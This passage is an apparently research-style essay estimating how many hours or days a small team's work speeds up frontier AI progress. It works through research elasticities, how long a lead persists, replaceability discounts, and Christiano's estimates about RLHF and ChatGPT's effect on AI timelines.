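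Companies' purchases might be better evidence than what their staff imagine. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff during that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computation per employee, computation and staff are probably good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above one for substitutes and below one when each input needs the other.

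Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computation. But they also tried a version that counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models were growing so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though computation was getting cheaper. In this version, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

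Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always one third of training computation, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of this fraction doesn't affect their results if it stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites.

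For a team of five, σ matters less than this dispute suggests. It describes what happens when labour grows enormously and computation doesn't. The effect of a very small addition depends mostly on how much labour contributes at present, and Cunningham and colleagues show that we can infer this from spending, by the same reasoning that makes spending a measure of effort. If a company spends sensibly and a third of its research budget goes to labour, 1% more labour raises research output by about a third of 1%.

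Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest an upper limit of 45%, the share of its research spending that did not go to Microsoft for computation. Multiplying a third by 0.6, Forethought's figure for duplication, gives a λ of 0.2. Spending shows only how useful companies believe chips and people are, and they may misjudge this.

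Estimates for research outside AI are similar. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older estimates, many based on patents, of how much the production of new ideas responds to research effort. These estimates range from 0.1 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5.

### More people or faster people

In Forethought's model, making every researcher think faster speeds up progress more than hiring extra researchers, because it doesn't increase how much they duplicate each other's work. The elasticity is 0.5 for thinking speed and 0.3 for the number of researchers. If frontier researchers use the tool built by the team of five, the elasticity for speed is the more relevant one, since saving researchers time is closer to speeding them up than to adding colleagues. Earlier, a tool that saved each of 5,000 researchers ten minutes a week appeared to bring AI forward by 1.7 days.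 That falls to about ten hours if half of AI progress comes from software and the elasticity for speed is 0.5.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also distinguishes coding from "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In this model, better coding matters less as a developer runs short of computation for experiments, but better taste remains valuable because researchers learn more from each experiment. A tool that helped researchers choose experiments would therefore speed up frontier progress more than one that helped them write the code.

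That model's developers say that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They now forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did, to a significant extent because they expect smaller gains from AI assistance before then. Such a large change, made mostly by rethinking the model, suggests that nobody should put much weight on an exact figure for how research responds to extra labour.

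### What data would settle it

To separate λ from β, researchers need cases in which labour changed and other things did not. A company that kept hiring while its chip deliveries were delayed would be informative, as would one that lost many researchers but kept its chips. Companies would have to publish several years of data on the number of people doing research (not just total staff), the computation used for experiments, and the resulting gains in efficiency.

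Experiments would be better still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, perhaps using AI agents in place of extra people to keep the cost down. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or twice both. Their answer for twice the researchers would give λ almost directly. Outside the companies, METR has estimated the returns to human effort in the NanoGPT speedrun, though only for a very small model.

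Any answer may go out of date quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Human researchers may therefore account for a shrinking part of the company's research effort. If so, estimates based on the years up to 2024, when people did nearly all the work, could overstate the effect of adding a few people today.

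### From research elasticity to overall elasticity

The research elasticity covers only algorithmic progress. Total progress also depends on the growth of physical computation, which a few extra researchers hardly affect. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. If 1% more labour raises the first growth rate by λ% and leaves the second alone, the total rises by λ% multiplied by the share of growth that comes from algorithms:

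e = λ × (growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of effective compute)

When efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold, the share is ln 3 divided by ln 15, or 41%. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, the share is 59%. Forethought assumes 50%. Tadepalli uses 46%, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* for improvements in the length of task that AI can complete. They argue that growth in compute has largely driven that trend. Estimates of the share vary much less than estimates of λ, so most of the uncertainty about e comes from λ.

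| Basis for the estimate | λ | e, if half of progress comes from algorithms | The team's year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effort alone | – | 1 | 8.8 hours |
| Christiano's guess | – | 0.3 (given directly) | 2.6 hours |
| Forethought's interviews | – | 0.24 (given directly) | 2.1 hours |
| Chess software | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.7 hours |
| Forethought's median | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.3 hours |
| Forethought's range | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.075 to 0.3 | 39 minutes to 2.6 hours |
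| Labour's share of spending | 0.2 | 0.10 | 53 minutes |

Christiano's guess is fairly plausible. It is at the top of Forethought's range, so 2.6 hours is more likely to be too high than too low, which makes it a sensible figure for a team that would rather overstate its effect. However, none of the estimates in the table comes from an experiment at a frontier company, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several share the same guesses about duplication and computation.

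Computation enters the calculation in two places. It limits experiments, which lowers λ, and it improves AI through larger training runs, which lowers e relative to λ. Christiano's 0.3 is an overall elasticity that already includes both effects, but Forethought's 0.3 is a research elasticity that includes only the first, so it should be halved to account for the second. Halving Christiano's number too is an easy mistake, which discounts for larger training runs twice and gives 1.3 hours instead of the 2.6 his guess implies.

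The same mistake can happen when converting a gain into time. Suppose λ is 0.3 and efficiency triples each year. The team's work then leaves algorithms 0.033% more efficient at the end of the year than they would have been without it. Dividing that gain by the growth rate of effective compute, ln 15, gives a speed-up of 64 minutes. This division already accounts for the growth in computation, so multiplying by the 41% share as well would wrongly cut the answer to 26 minutes.

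## How long does an early gain last?

The estimates so far describe how far ahead the field is at the end of the team's year. The colleague is worried about a level of AI that may be several years away, and a lead of a few hours now may shrink by then because the field is growing. If ten times as many people work on AI in a few years, they will get through an hour of today's research in much less than an hour, so having it already done will save them less time.

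### From research input to time saved

Persistence, the fraction of the lead that remains, follows from the production function for algorithmic efficiency (A) and research labour (L):

growth of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by A^β leaves only labour and a constant on the right:

A^β · (growth of A) = c · L^λ

Because growth is proportional, the left-hand side is the speed at which A^β rises, divided by β. Adding up both sides from today (time 0) until a later time T gives:

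A_T^β − A_0^β = β · c · (sum of L^λ from 0 to T)

Erdil and colleagues solve the equation the same way. From a given starting point, efficiency depends only on accumulated research input, which is L^λ added up over time. They describe this input as a factor that rescales time, so a field with more of it makes the same progress in less time.

Reaching a threshold therefore takes a fixed total of accumulated input, and the team supplies a little of it in advance. If ΔL people join a field of L₀ people for a time Δt, they raise L^λ by a fraction λ · ΔL/L₀. Their extra input is λ · (ΔL/L₀) · L₀^λ · Δt, which the field no longer has to supply later. By the time of the threshold the field has L_T people and supplies input at a rate of L_T^λ. Dividing the extra input by that rate gives the time saved:

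speed-up = λ · (ΔL / L₀) · Δt · (L₀ / L_T)^λ

The last factor is the persistence. It equals one if the field stays the same size and falls as the field grows. The product of the earlier factors is the initial gain.

The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, no longer appears in the result. It affects how much input the field needs to reach the threshold, but that total is the same with or without the team. As ideas get harder to find, the team's head start becomes a smaller percentage of efficiency, but a day of anyone else's work also adds a smaller percentage, so the head start is still worth the same number of days. β matters only indirectly, because when it is high, AI takes longer to reach the threshold and the field has more time to grow.

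### The team's year, some years later

If λ is 0.5, towards the top of Forethought's range, the team of five's 0.1% addition to the field's labour for a year produces an initial gain of 0.18 days, or 4.4 hours. If the field has grown from 5,000 people to 50,000 when AI reaches the threshold, the persistence is 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, and 1.4 hours of the gain remain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. If the field grew at that rate, it would grow tenfold in two to three and a half years.

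The 1.4-hour figure counts only algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows fourfold each year, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, and the threshold arrives about 37 minutes early. The calculation should use algorithms' share of growth at the time the threshold is reached. If companies had stopped adding compute by then, the threshold would arrive the full 1.4 hours early.

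| λ | Gain at the end of the year | Left after the field grows tenfold | Left after it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 hours | 1.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| 0.3 | 2.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 26 minutes |
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |

The table gives hours of algorithmic progress, before adjusting for training compute. A higher λ makes the team's work count for more at first, but also makes the larger future field more productive, so the lead shrinks faster. With tenfold growth, the remaining lead is at most 1.4 hours, whatever the value of λ. The disagreement about λ therefore matters much less for a distant threshold than for the initial gain.

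The formula treats c as constant, but c includes the chips available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 36-fold in three years. In Forethought's model, research input rises with the number of chips to the power 0.3, so 36 times as many chips would almost triple research input. That would cut the 37 minutes to about 12.

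Estimates of β give a rough check on whether so much fading is plausible. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, it rises 27-fold in three years, and research input must rise by a factor of 27^β to keep up with the increasing difficulty. That factor is 2.3 with Forethought's β of 0.25, and 4.9 with the 0.48 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess software. In the example, input rises 3.2-fold, which is between the two. With chips included, input rises about ninefold, which would fit only if algorithmic progress sped up or β were higher than either estimate.

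### Does a small early push have large later effects?

Many people have the opposite intuition, that early gains compound. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes this argument against Christiano's view that safety research adds little to AI progress. It points out that technological progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and argues that raising an exponential even slightly early on has large consequences later. Its graph shows two exponential curves, and the one with a small early push reaches the first "lethal" AI years before the other.

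Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the push in the graph was not small, since it was worth between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He argued that compounding makes no difference to the time saved if capability grows in proportion to its own level.

Conjecture answered that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment today, compounding at 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. The $2 billion does grow to $12.4 billion, but the time gained stays the same if the field's total investment also grows at 20% a year. If that total is $100 billion today, the discovery raises it to $102 billion, a level it would otherwise have reached 40 days later. After ten years, the total is $632 billion with the discovery and $619 billion without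 it, and the smaller total would still take 40 days to reach $632 billion.

One commenter thought the argument might work if growth were faster than exponential. It doesn't, as long as growth depends only on the current level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the speed of growth at level A as f(A) and adds up the time needed for each small step:

time to reach A′ = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A′

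Raising A from A₀ to a slightly higher level removes the first part of this integral and leaves the rest unchanged, so A reaches every later threshold sooner by the same amount of time, whatever the shape of f. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at a speed of A² a year, it goes to infinity after one year. Raising it from 1 to 1.01 at the start makes it reach every later level, and infinity, 3.6 days sooner.

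When growth is this fast, a push saves more time if it comes early. The same 1% push at A = 10 would save only about nine hours. But neither lead grows after the push.

In the same discussion, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology, described preliminary data. If an underlying trend fixed the pace of progress, we could not use an unusually large advance to predict when later advances would come. If progress were the sum of separate advances, a large one would put the field ahead permanently. The researchers tentatively concluded that a large advance did not change the rate of later progress, which suggests that its lead lasts. However, they had little data and did no rigorous statistics, and they would have needed to detect a small slowdown. With a β of 0.25, a sudden 10% gain in efficiency would slow later growth by only about 2%.

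### What could make the gain grow

Conjecture's better argument is about investment. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture argues that once the technique became public, models looked more impressive and were more useful to customers, which brought in attention and money. One commenter thought the technique had hardly affected timelines, but agreed that any effect must have come almost entirely through investment.

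Investment is a second variable, so the one-variable result no longer applies. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. They say this is clearly already happening at the level of a single company.

Even so, this loop can't make a lead longer than it was at the start. Imagine a copy of the field that runs four hours ahead in everything, including algorithms, chips, staff and money. The team's work brings the real field level with this copy in algorithms only. The real field is still behind in everything else, so it can't overtake the copy, and its lead over where it would have been never exceeds four hours. The loop can only slow the fading. (This assumes that having more of one input never slows the growth of another.)

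The gain grows only if the project attracts more money or talent than its improvement to AI would attract by itself. A striking demonstration might do this, as ChatGPT is widely thought to have done. Suppose publicity about the team's tool makes the field permanently 0.1% larger, adding five people now and fifty when the field is ten times as big. If the field triples every year and λ is 0.5, the lead is 3.4 hours after one year and 5.5 hours once the field has grown tenfold. It levels off at eight hours, the time the field takes to grow by 0.1%. If the field were not growing, the lead would increase by 4.4 hours every year for as long as the extra people stayed.

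So five people who join permanently, and whose number grows as fast as the field, matter about four times as much by then as five people who work for one year. This comparison doesn't establish whether a reasoning tool would attract anybody. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations, not current revenue. There are no good data on how much more money a given improvement in AI brings in.

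In the discussion, Christiano found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring timelines forward by half a year. He expected some of the gain to disappear because raising investment, making better chips, training people and building products all take time, and better AI speeds them up by less than a year. His persistence of 0.5 is much higher than the 0.14 in the team's example (37 minutes out of 4.4 hours). He did not base it on data, but it is reasonable for work that impresses investors, while 0.14 suits work that few people outside the field notice.

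### When AI systems do the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a different loop, in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. If the persistence formula applied to this workforce, the 900-fold increase in labour from Forethought's interviews would divide the team's remaining 1.4 hours by 900^0.5, or 30, leaving less than three minutes.

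That calculation is wrong because the formula assumes that the field grows on the same dates with or without the team. This is roughly true of hiring, but automated researchers arrive when AI is good enough to do the work, and the team has made that happen slightly sooner.

To correct the formula, let H be the part of the research effort that grows on its own schedule, and let AI's help multiply research input by A^φ, where φ measures how much better algorithms add to it:

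growth of A = c · H^λ · A^(φ−β)

This is the original equation with φ − β in place of −β, so the time saved doesn't depend on φ, just as it didn't depend on β. Only growth in H makes the lead fade. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, no input grows independently of AI progress, so the lead doesn't fade.

In the running example, automated research would therefore begin 37 minutes early. If progress after that is so fast that growth in the number of chips hardly matters, every later level of AI also arrives 37 minutes early, whether progress then accelerates or slows down. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, using a self-reported productivity gain that they consider too high. Crossing 15% would make AI progress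 much faster but wouldn't change how long the team's lead lasts.

The lead does shrink if automation follows a schedule that the team can't affect. In one version of Forethought's model, AI's contribution to research builds up over five years as companies add computation. At the median, software progress ends up eight times as fast, which reduces the 1.4-hour lead to about ten minutes. Forethought's range of 2 to 32 times gives a lead of between 42 minutes and less than three minutes. How much the lead shrinks therefore depends on whether automating research requires mainly better algorithms or more chips, and it probably requires both.

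A lead that stays the same length in time can still become a larger lead in capability. If software progress is eight times as fast, 37 minutes bring about as much progress as five hours do today.

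## How much of the work would have been done anyway?

If the team of five had never built their tool, someone else might have done the same work. Another person might have taken the job or grant and done the work at about the same time, or another group might have made the same discovery months or years later. Either possibility reduces the team's effect, and this reduction is the replaceability discount. The two need different calculations because a replacement in a job changes how many people the field gains, while a later discovery changes how long the field stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

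### If somebody else takes the job

Much of the thinking about replacement comes from career advice. The philosopher MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned this one down, the charity would hire somebody else, who might save nine. In that case, taking the job saves one extra life a week, 90% fewer than the ten she would save directly.

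MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes climate change worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with that engineer than with the replacement. Somebody considering a research job at an AI company could likewise argue that taking it would hasten dangerous AI only if they would speed up the work more than their replacement. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex in practice.

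*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) admits that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had sometimes treated the direct effect of a job as close to zero because someone else would do it, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The organisation has apologised for using the argument this way. If someone turns down a job, the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is also usually the best candidate, and the next one may be a good deal worse. If the first candidate takes the job, the next is free to do something useful elsewhere. It is therefore very uncertain how much to discount a job's effect for replaceability, and a 50% discount would still leave half of a large harm.

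### How many jobs does one more worker add?

Economics gives a rough way to estimate the discount. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many more jobs of a given kind exist if one more person looks for one. The extra applicant lowers wages very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers leave for different fields. If D measures how strongly employers respond to wages and S measures how strongly workers do, the result is:

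extra jobs = D / (D + S)

When the two responses are equally strong, one more worker adds half a job. The number of jobs added is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in UK medical training. It is probably below a half in banking, because people can easily move between banking and similar work, and above a half in charities, because their staff often strongly prefer that kind of job. It is close to one for very specialised posts that employers struggle to fill. Economists have measured these responses in few individual industries, so the figures are mostly informed guesses.

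Kuhn adds in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire everyone who is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so a new employee there seems to displace nobody. Christiano replied that such a firm's hiring standard probably rises slightly as more people enter its sector. Some displacement then happens at other firms, where the new employee doesn't see it. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the number of extra jobs in an ordinary market at 0.2 to 0.8.

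At leading AI companies, a relatively large share of an employee's work probably would not have been done otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that these companies' high salaries and fast hiring point to a shortage of talent. It considers "someone else would have done it" a weak argument for taking a harmful job there, even though many people apply.

### Following the chain of replacements

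Comparing a worker only with the next candidate leaves out what that candidate would do without the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect", because each replacement sets off another.

Suppose Ana accepts a research job at a frontier company. If she refused, there would be a 70% chance that the company would hire Luis, who gets 90% as much done, and a 30% chance that the post would stay empty. Without Ana, the company could expect 0.63 person-years of work a year from that post, so she adds 0.37.

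Luis now has to look elsewhere. Suppose he has a 50% chance of finding another frontier job, and the same odds apply there. The expected gain from his move is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.37, or about 0.12 person-years. The person he displaces may move too, which adds about 0.04. The total for the whole chain is 0.54 person-years.

In a field of 5,000, the simple share-of-effort method estimates that a person-year speeds up progress by 105 minutes. The estimate for Ana's year is 57 minutes if we count the full chain of displaced people, but 39 if we compare her only with Luis. If everyone displaced found other frontier work, the chain would add up to a whole person-year and Ana's year would count for the full 105 minutes, even though Luis would probably have taken her job. With these numbers, whether displaced people leave the field matters more than how good the replacement is.

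If the five team members leave frontier jobs to build their tool, the chain also reduces the frontier's loss from five person-years to 2.7, because other people fill some of the gaps. The project then slows the frontier on balance if the tool's relevance factor is below 0.54.

### When another group makes the discovery later

Now suppose the team discovers a training method while building its tool. The method makes frontier models 10% more efficient, and every frontier developer adopts it as soon as the team publishes. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold, a 10% gain is worth 13 days of progress. But another group of five, nine months into a year-long project, would have found the same method three months later.

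For those three months, the field is 13 days ahead of where it would have been. After the date when the other group would have succeeded, the field would have had the same 10% gain even without the team, so nearly all of the lead disappears.

Part of the remaining contribution is the labour saved because the other group can stop three months early, which frees 1.25 person-years for different problems. With Forethought's median research elasticity of 0.3, five person-years brought AI forward by 64 minutes, so 1.25 person-years would bring it forward by 16 minutes.

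Researchers also had better models and cheaper experiments for three months. If this made their work 0.5% faster (an invented figure), they made an extra 11 hours of algorithmic progress. Since algorithms account for 41% of the growth in effective compute, that puts AI as a whole 4.4 hours further ahead.

Follow-up work speeds up the field less than it appears to, because the people who spend the three months improving the new method would otherwise have done other research, which now has to wait. Once both are finished, the field may be no further ahead than if it had done them in the opposite order. The gain lasts longer if the improvements have to come one after another, because an early start then brings each of them forward, and adding people later can't make up for a late start.

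| When AI would otherwise reach the level | How much earlier it does so |
|---|---|
| Two weeks to three months after publication | 13 days |
| Soon after the three-month lead ends | 4.7 hours |
| After the field has grown tenfold | 2.3 hours |

Nobody knows when AI will reach a dangerous level. If every day in the next ten years is equally likely, there is a 2.5% chance that it happens during the three-month lead. Multiplying 13 days by 2.5% gives an average speedup of 7.8 hours, which is more than the effects that outlast the lead contribute. If the other group had been six months behind, the average speedup from the lead would be about 16 hours. If nobody else would have found the method for ten years, AI would reach nearly any level in that decade 13 days early.

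### Does inevitable work have any effect?

Christiano addressed a version of this question in 2023, when he defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued, in part, that as RLHF became more commercially important, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. One critic thought that Christiano's work had either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or done harm by speeding up AI.

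Christiano replied that doing things sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. By the critic's reasoning, making language models larger would have no effect on AI progress either, since somebody would have done it eventually. Even if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to compare the harm with the benefits.

This seems right, though incomplete. Calling a discovery inevitable rules out a permanent lead, but the lead could still be a week or five years. Christiano also could not dismiss the harm by calling RLHF inevitable while claiming a benefit from having it early. He avoided this inconsistency with an argument about timing. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered much to anyone's business, and he thought others would have developed it by the time it did. Safety researchers would then have had several years'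 head start on harder problems, while companies gained little.

Another critic doubted that others would have been ready, arguing that Anthropic was the only other company to set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Neither Schulman nor Anthropic is a good test of whether others would have done the work anyway, because both were close to Christiano's circle.

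They also disagreed about the next-best method. Christiano thought that training a model on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well. If developers could already get an 8% gain from a substitute, a method that gave a 10% gain would put the field only 2.5 days ahead, not 13, for as long as the lead lasted. The critic cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as evidence that the substitute was much worse. Another participant had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others blamed poor training data, which would make Sydney weak evidence about the method. They also disagreed about how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI, but much of that disagreement came from defining investment differently.

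The objection Christiano found most compelling was that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had wanted to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but most of these methods didn't work well even with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed.

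### Evidence from scientific races

Research on protein structures offers some evidence on how often a rival finishes the same work. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public database of these structures, to find cases in which two teams raced to the same discovery. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, reports more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017.

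Teams that lost a race to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, according to Hill and Stein's 2023 draft. Their papers received about a fifth fewer citations, so other scientists still made considerable use of them. In these races, the field would usually have had nearly the same result from another team if the winner had never existed.

The low dropout rate also suggests that a discovery frees little of a rival's time for other work if the rival is close behind. In the example of the three-month lead, the other group might well carry on and publish, which would remove most of the 16-minute gain. A rival that had only just started would have more reason to switch to another problem.

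Because the study looks only at races, it doesn't measure how many discoveries have a rival. In a survey published in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists had lost a race at least once in their careers. Races are therefore common, but most discoveries may still not have a close second, since a scientist may publish dozens of papers and lose only one race.

The most valuable discoveries are probably the most likely to have been made by someone else anyway. In the model from Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors. If AI research works the same way, a project's relevance factor and its replaceability discount tend to rise together. Combining a high relevance factor with the discount for an average project would then overstate the contribution of a team that discovers something very useful to frontier developers,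 because other people had good reason to look for the same thing.

Deaths provide evidence about what happens when an important person stops working. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. They found that the scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterwards, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. An unusually large share of these extra papers became highly cited, and many of the authors were new to the field.

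So a leading scientist may keep some people out, and others partly fill the gap when that scientist dies. This supports a discount above zero, but we can't infer its size from the 8.6%. The newcomers may have pursued quite different ideas, and a count of papers doesn't show whether they made the discoveries the dead scientist would have made, or how many years later.

### Market forces and cheaper automation

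Competitors in AI have a lot of money to spend on catching up. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* expects the incentives for making AI more capable to far outweigh anything a few extra 80,000 Hours readers could add. Another thinks some capabilities research has less effect because others are doing very similar work, or because it suits only today's hardware and models.

Forethought describes how such forces could erase an early lead in a particular application of AI, such as the team's reasoning tool. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If they haven't, a non-profit that builds a tool may displace a company that would have built it for profit. Progress on the application then returns to its former path unless the non-profit keeps working on it. Automation can also make the work easy for others to repeat later.

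A change in technology might make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought expects a carefully chosen dataset to stay useful for longer than software built around one model.

It doesn't conclude that such projects are futile, because the market might take a year or two to catch up, and a short lead can be valuable at a crucial moment. Some leads should also last longer, particularly in applications that companies have little reason to build, or in work that is hard to automate with AI because it needs human participants or slow biological experiments.

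Better automation reduces how much work the team's tool saves. Suppose building the tool takes five person-years now, but in two years somebody else could build it in one person-year with better agents. After those two years, the team has saved one person-year of work, not five. The persistence calculation includes a similar adjustment for a later field getting through today's research faster, so anyone who uses both should check that they don't adjust for the same speedup twice.

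These forces probably don't affect all of the team's work equally. Frontier developers have a strong incentive to find a better training method, but a much weaker one to find a better way of checking arguments. If so, the team's effect on the frontier would fade sooner than its lead in reasoning tools.

### Do AI agents shorten leads?

AI agents could copy a published method or help another group discover it independently, and these have opposite effects on the estimate. Quick copying lets more developers use the team's method from the start, which makes the 13-day figure more realistic because it assumes that everyone adopts the method immediately. Faster independent discovery ends the team's lead sooner.

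Reproducing a method from a paper has probably become faster, because it is often a well-defined task of the kind that OpenAI's research system can now carry out. This makes it harder for a company to keep an advantage once it has published the details.

It is harder to say whether agents have sped up independent discovery by as much. Agents that write code and run experiments could shorten a lead a lot if several groups have the idea and haven't had time to test it, but they may not shorten it by much if nobody else has thought of it. The researchers who told Leake that ideas are easy to come by and that testing them takes a lot of resources would presumably expect agents to shorten leads a lot.

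Suppose the other group's remaining three months consist of two months of coding and analysis and one month of waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the coding and analysis four times as fast, the lead falls to a month and a half, and its average benefit falls from 7.8 hours to 3.9. Faster coding and analysis can't bring the lead below one month, because the experiments still have to run and chips are scarce.

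### Avoiding a double discount

An estimate based on research elasticity and persistence already accounts for some replacement, because both allow for other people doing the same work. Subtracting the average chance of rediscovery from the team's figure would therefore count that replacement twice.

Replacement in a job or a grant is different, because it changes how much labour the field gains. Suppose that without the team, there is a 40% chance that the funder would have paid five other people to build a similar tool. Suppose also that they would have done it 90% as well, and that they will now work outside AI. The team then adds 64% of its five person-years. With Christiano's overall elasticity of 0.3, this reduces the speed-up from 2.6 hours to 1.7, before accounting for persistence.

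Any further adjustment should reflect how this project differs from an average one. The estimate of 1.7 hours is too high if three other groups are about to release the same tool, and it could be far too low if the tool depends on an idea that nobody else would have had for ten years.

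## How many days have been attributed to real cases?

Few people have publicly estimated how many days a real project cut from the wait for advanced AI. Most of the existing figures come from comments on internet forums, and Christiano supplied nearly all of them. He gave his fullest estimate in early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while arguing with critics about whether his work on RLHF had done harm.

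### ChatGPT and the extra $10 billion

One critic thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. When Christiano asked how much investment there was altogether, the critic guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

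The critic also argued, roughly, that $10 billion was a modest claim for ChatGPT's effect on investment. Investment might vary by 50% from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on how well AI products were doing. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT was by far the most successful of them. Christiano added, in the critic's favour, that the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would together produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. Many causes could therefore each have an effect as large as the one the critic claimed for ChatGPT.

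Adding $10 billion to investment of $200 billion to $500 billion raises it by 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that such a rise would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He said the answer depended on details such as how fast investment was growing anyway, how quickly returns diminished and how much skilled people mattered. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

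He didn't show his working, but it is easy to redo. If progress rose in proportion to investment, a 2% rise lasting one year would save 7.3 days and a 5% rise would save 18. For the 5% rise to save less than a week, the elasticity of progress with respect to investment must be below 0.38. This fits Christiano's guess of 0.3 for extra researchers, which would give 2.2 to 5.5 days. But investment also buys chips, so progress should respond more to extra investment than to researchers alone.

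The elasticity behind the longer estimate of one to two weeks depends on how long the rise lasts. The table pairs one week with the 2% rise and two weeks with the 5% rise, on the assumption that the lead doesn't fade.

| How long investment stays higher | Elasticity if 2% saves one week | Elasticity if 5% saves two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.08 |

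An elasticity of 0.3 therefore matches a rise that lasts about three years. Even a permanent rise can't save more time than investment takes to grow by the same percentage. If investment doubles every year, that limit is 10 days for a 2% rise and 26 days for a 5% rise. Both ends of Christiano's range of one to two weeks are below the corresponding limits, so it seems a reasonable conversion of the critic's figures into time.

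### Was this money more harmful than average?

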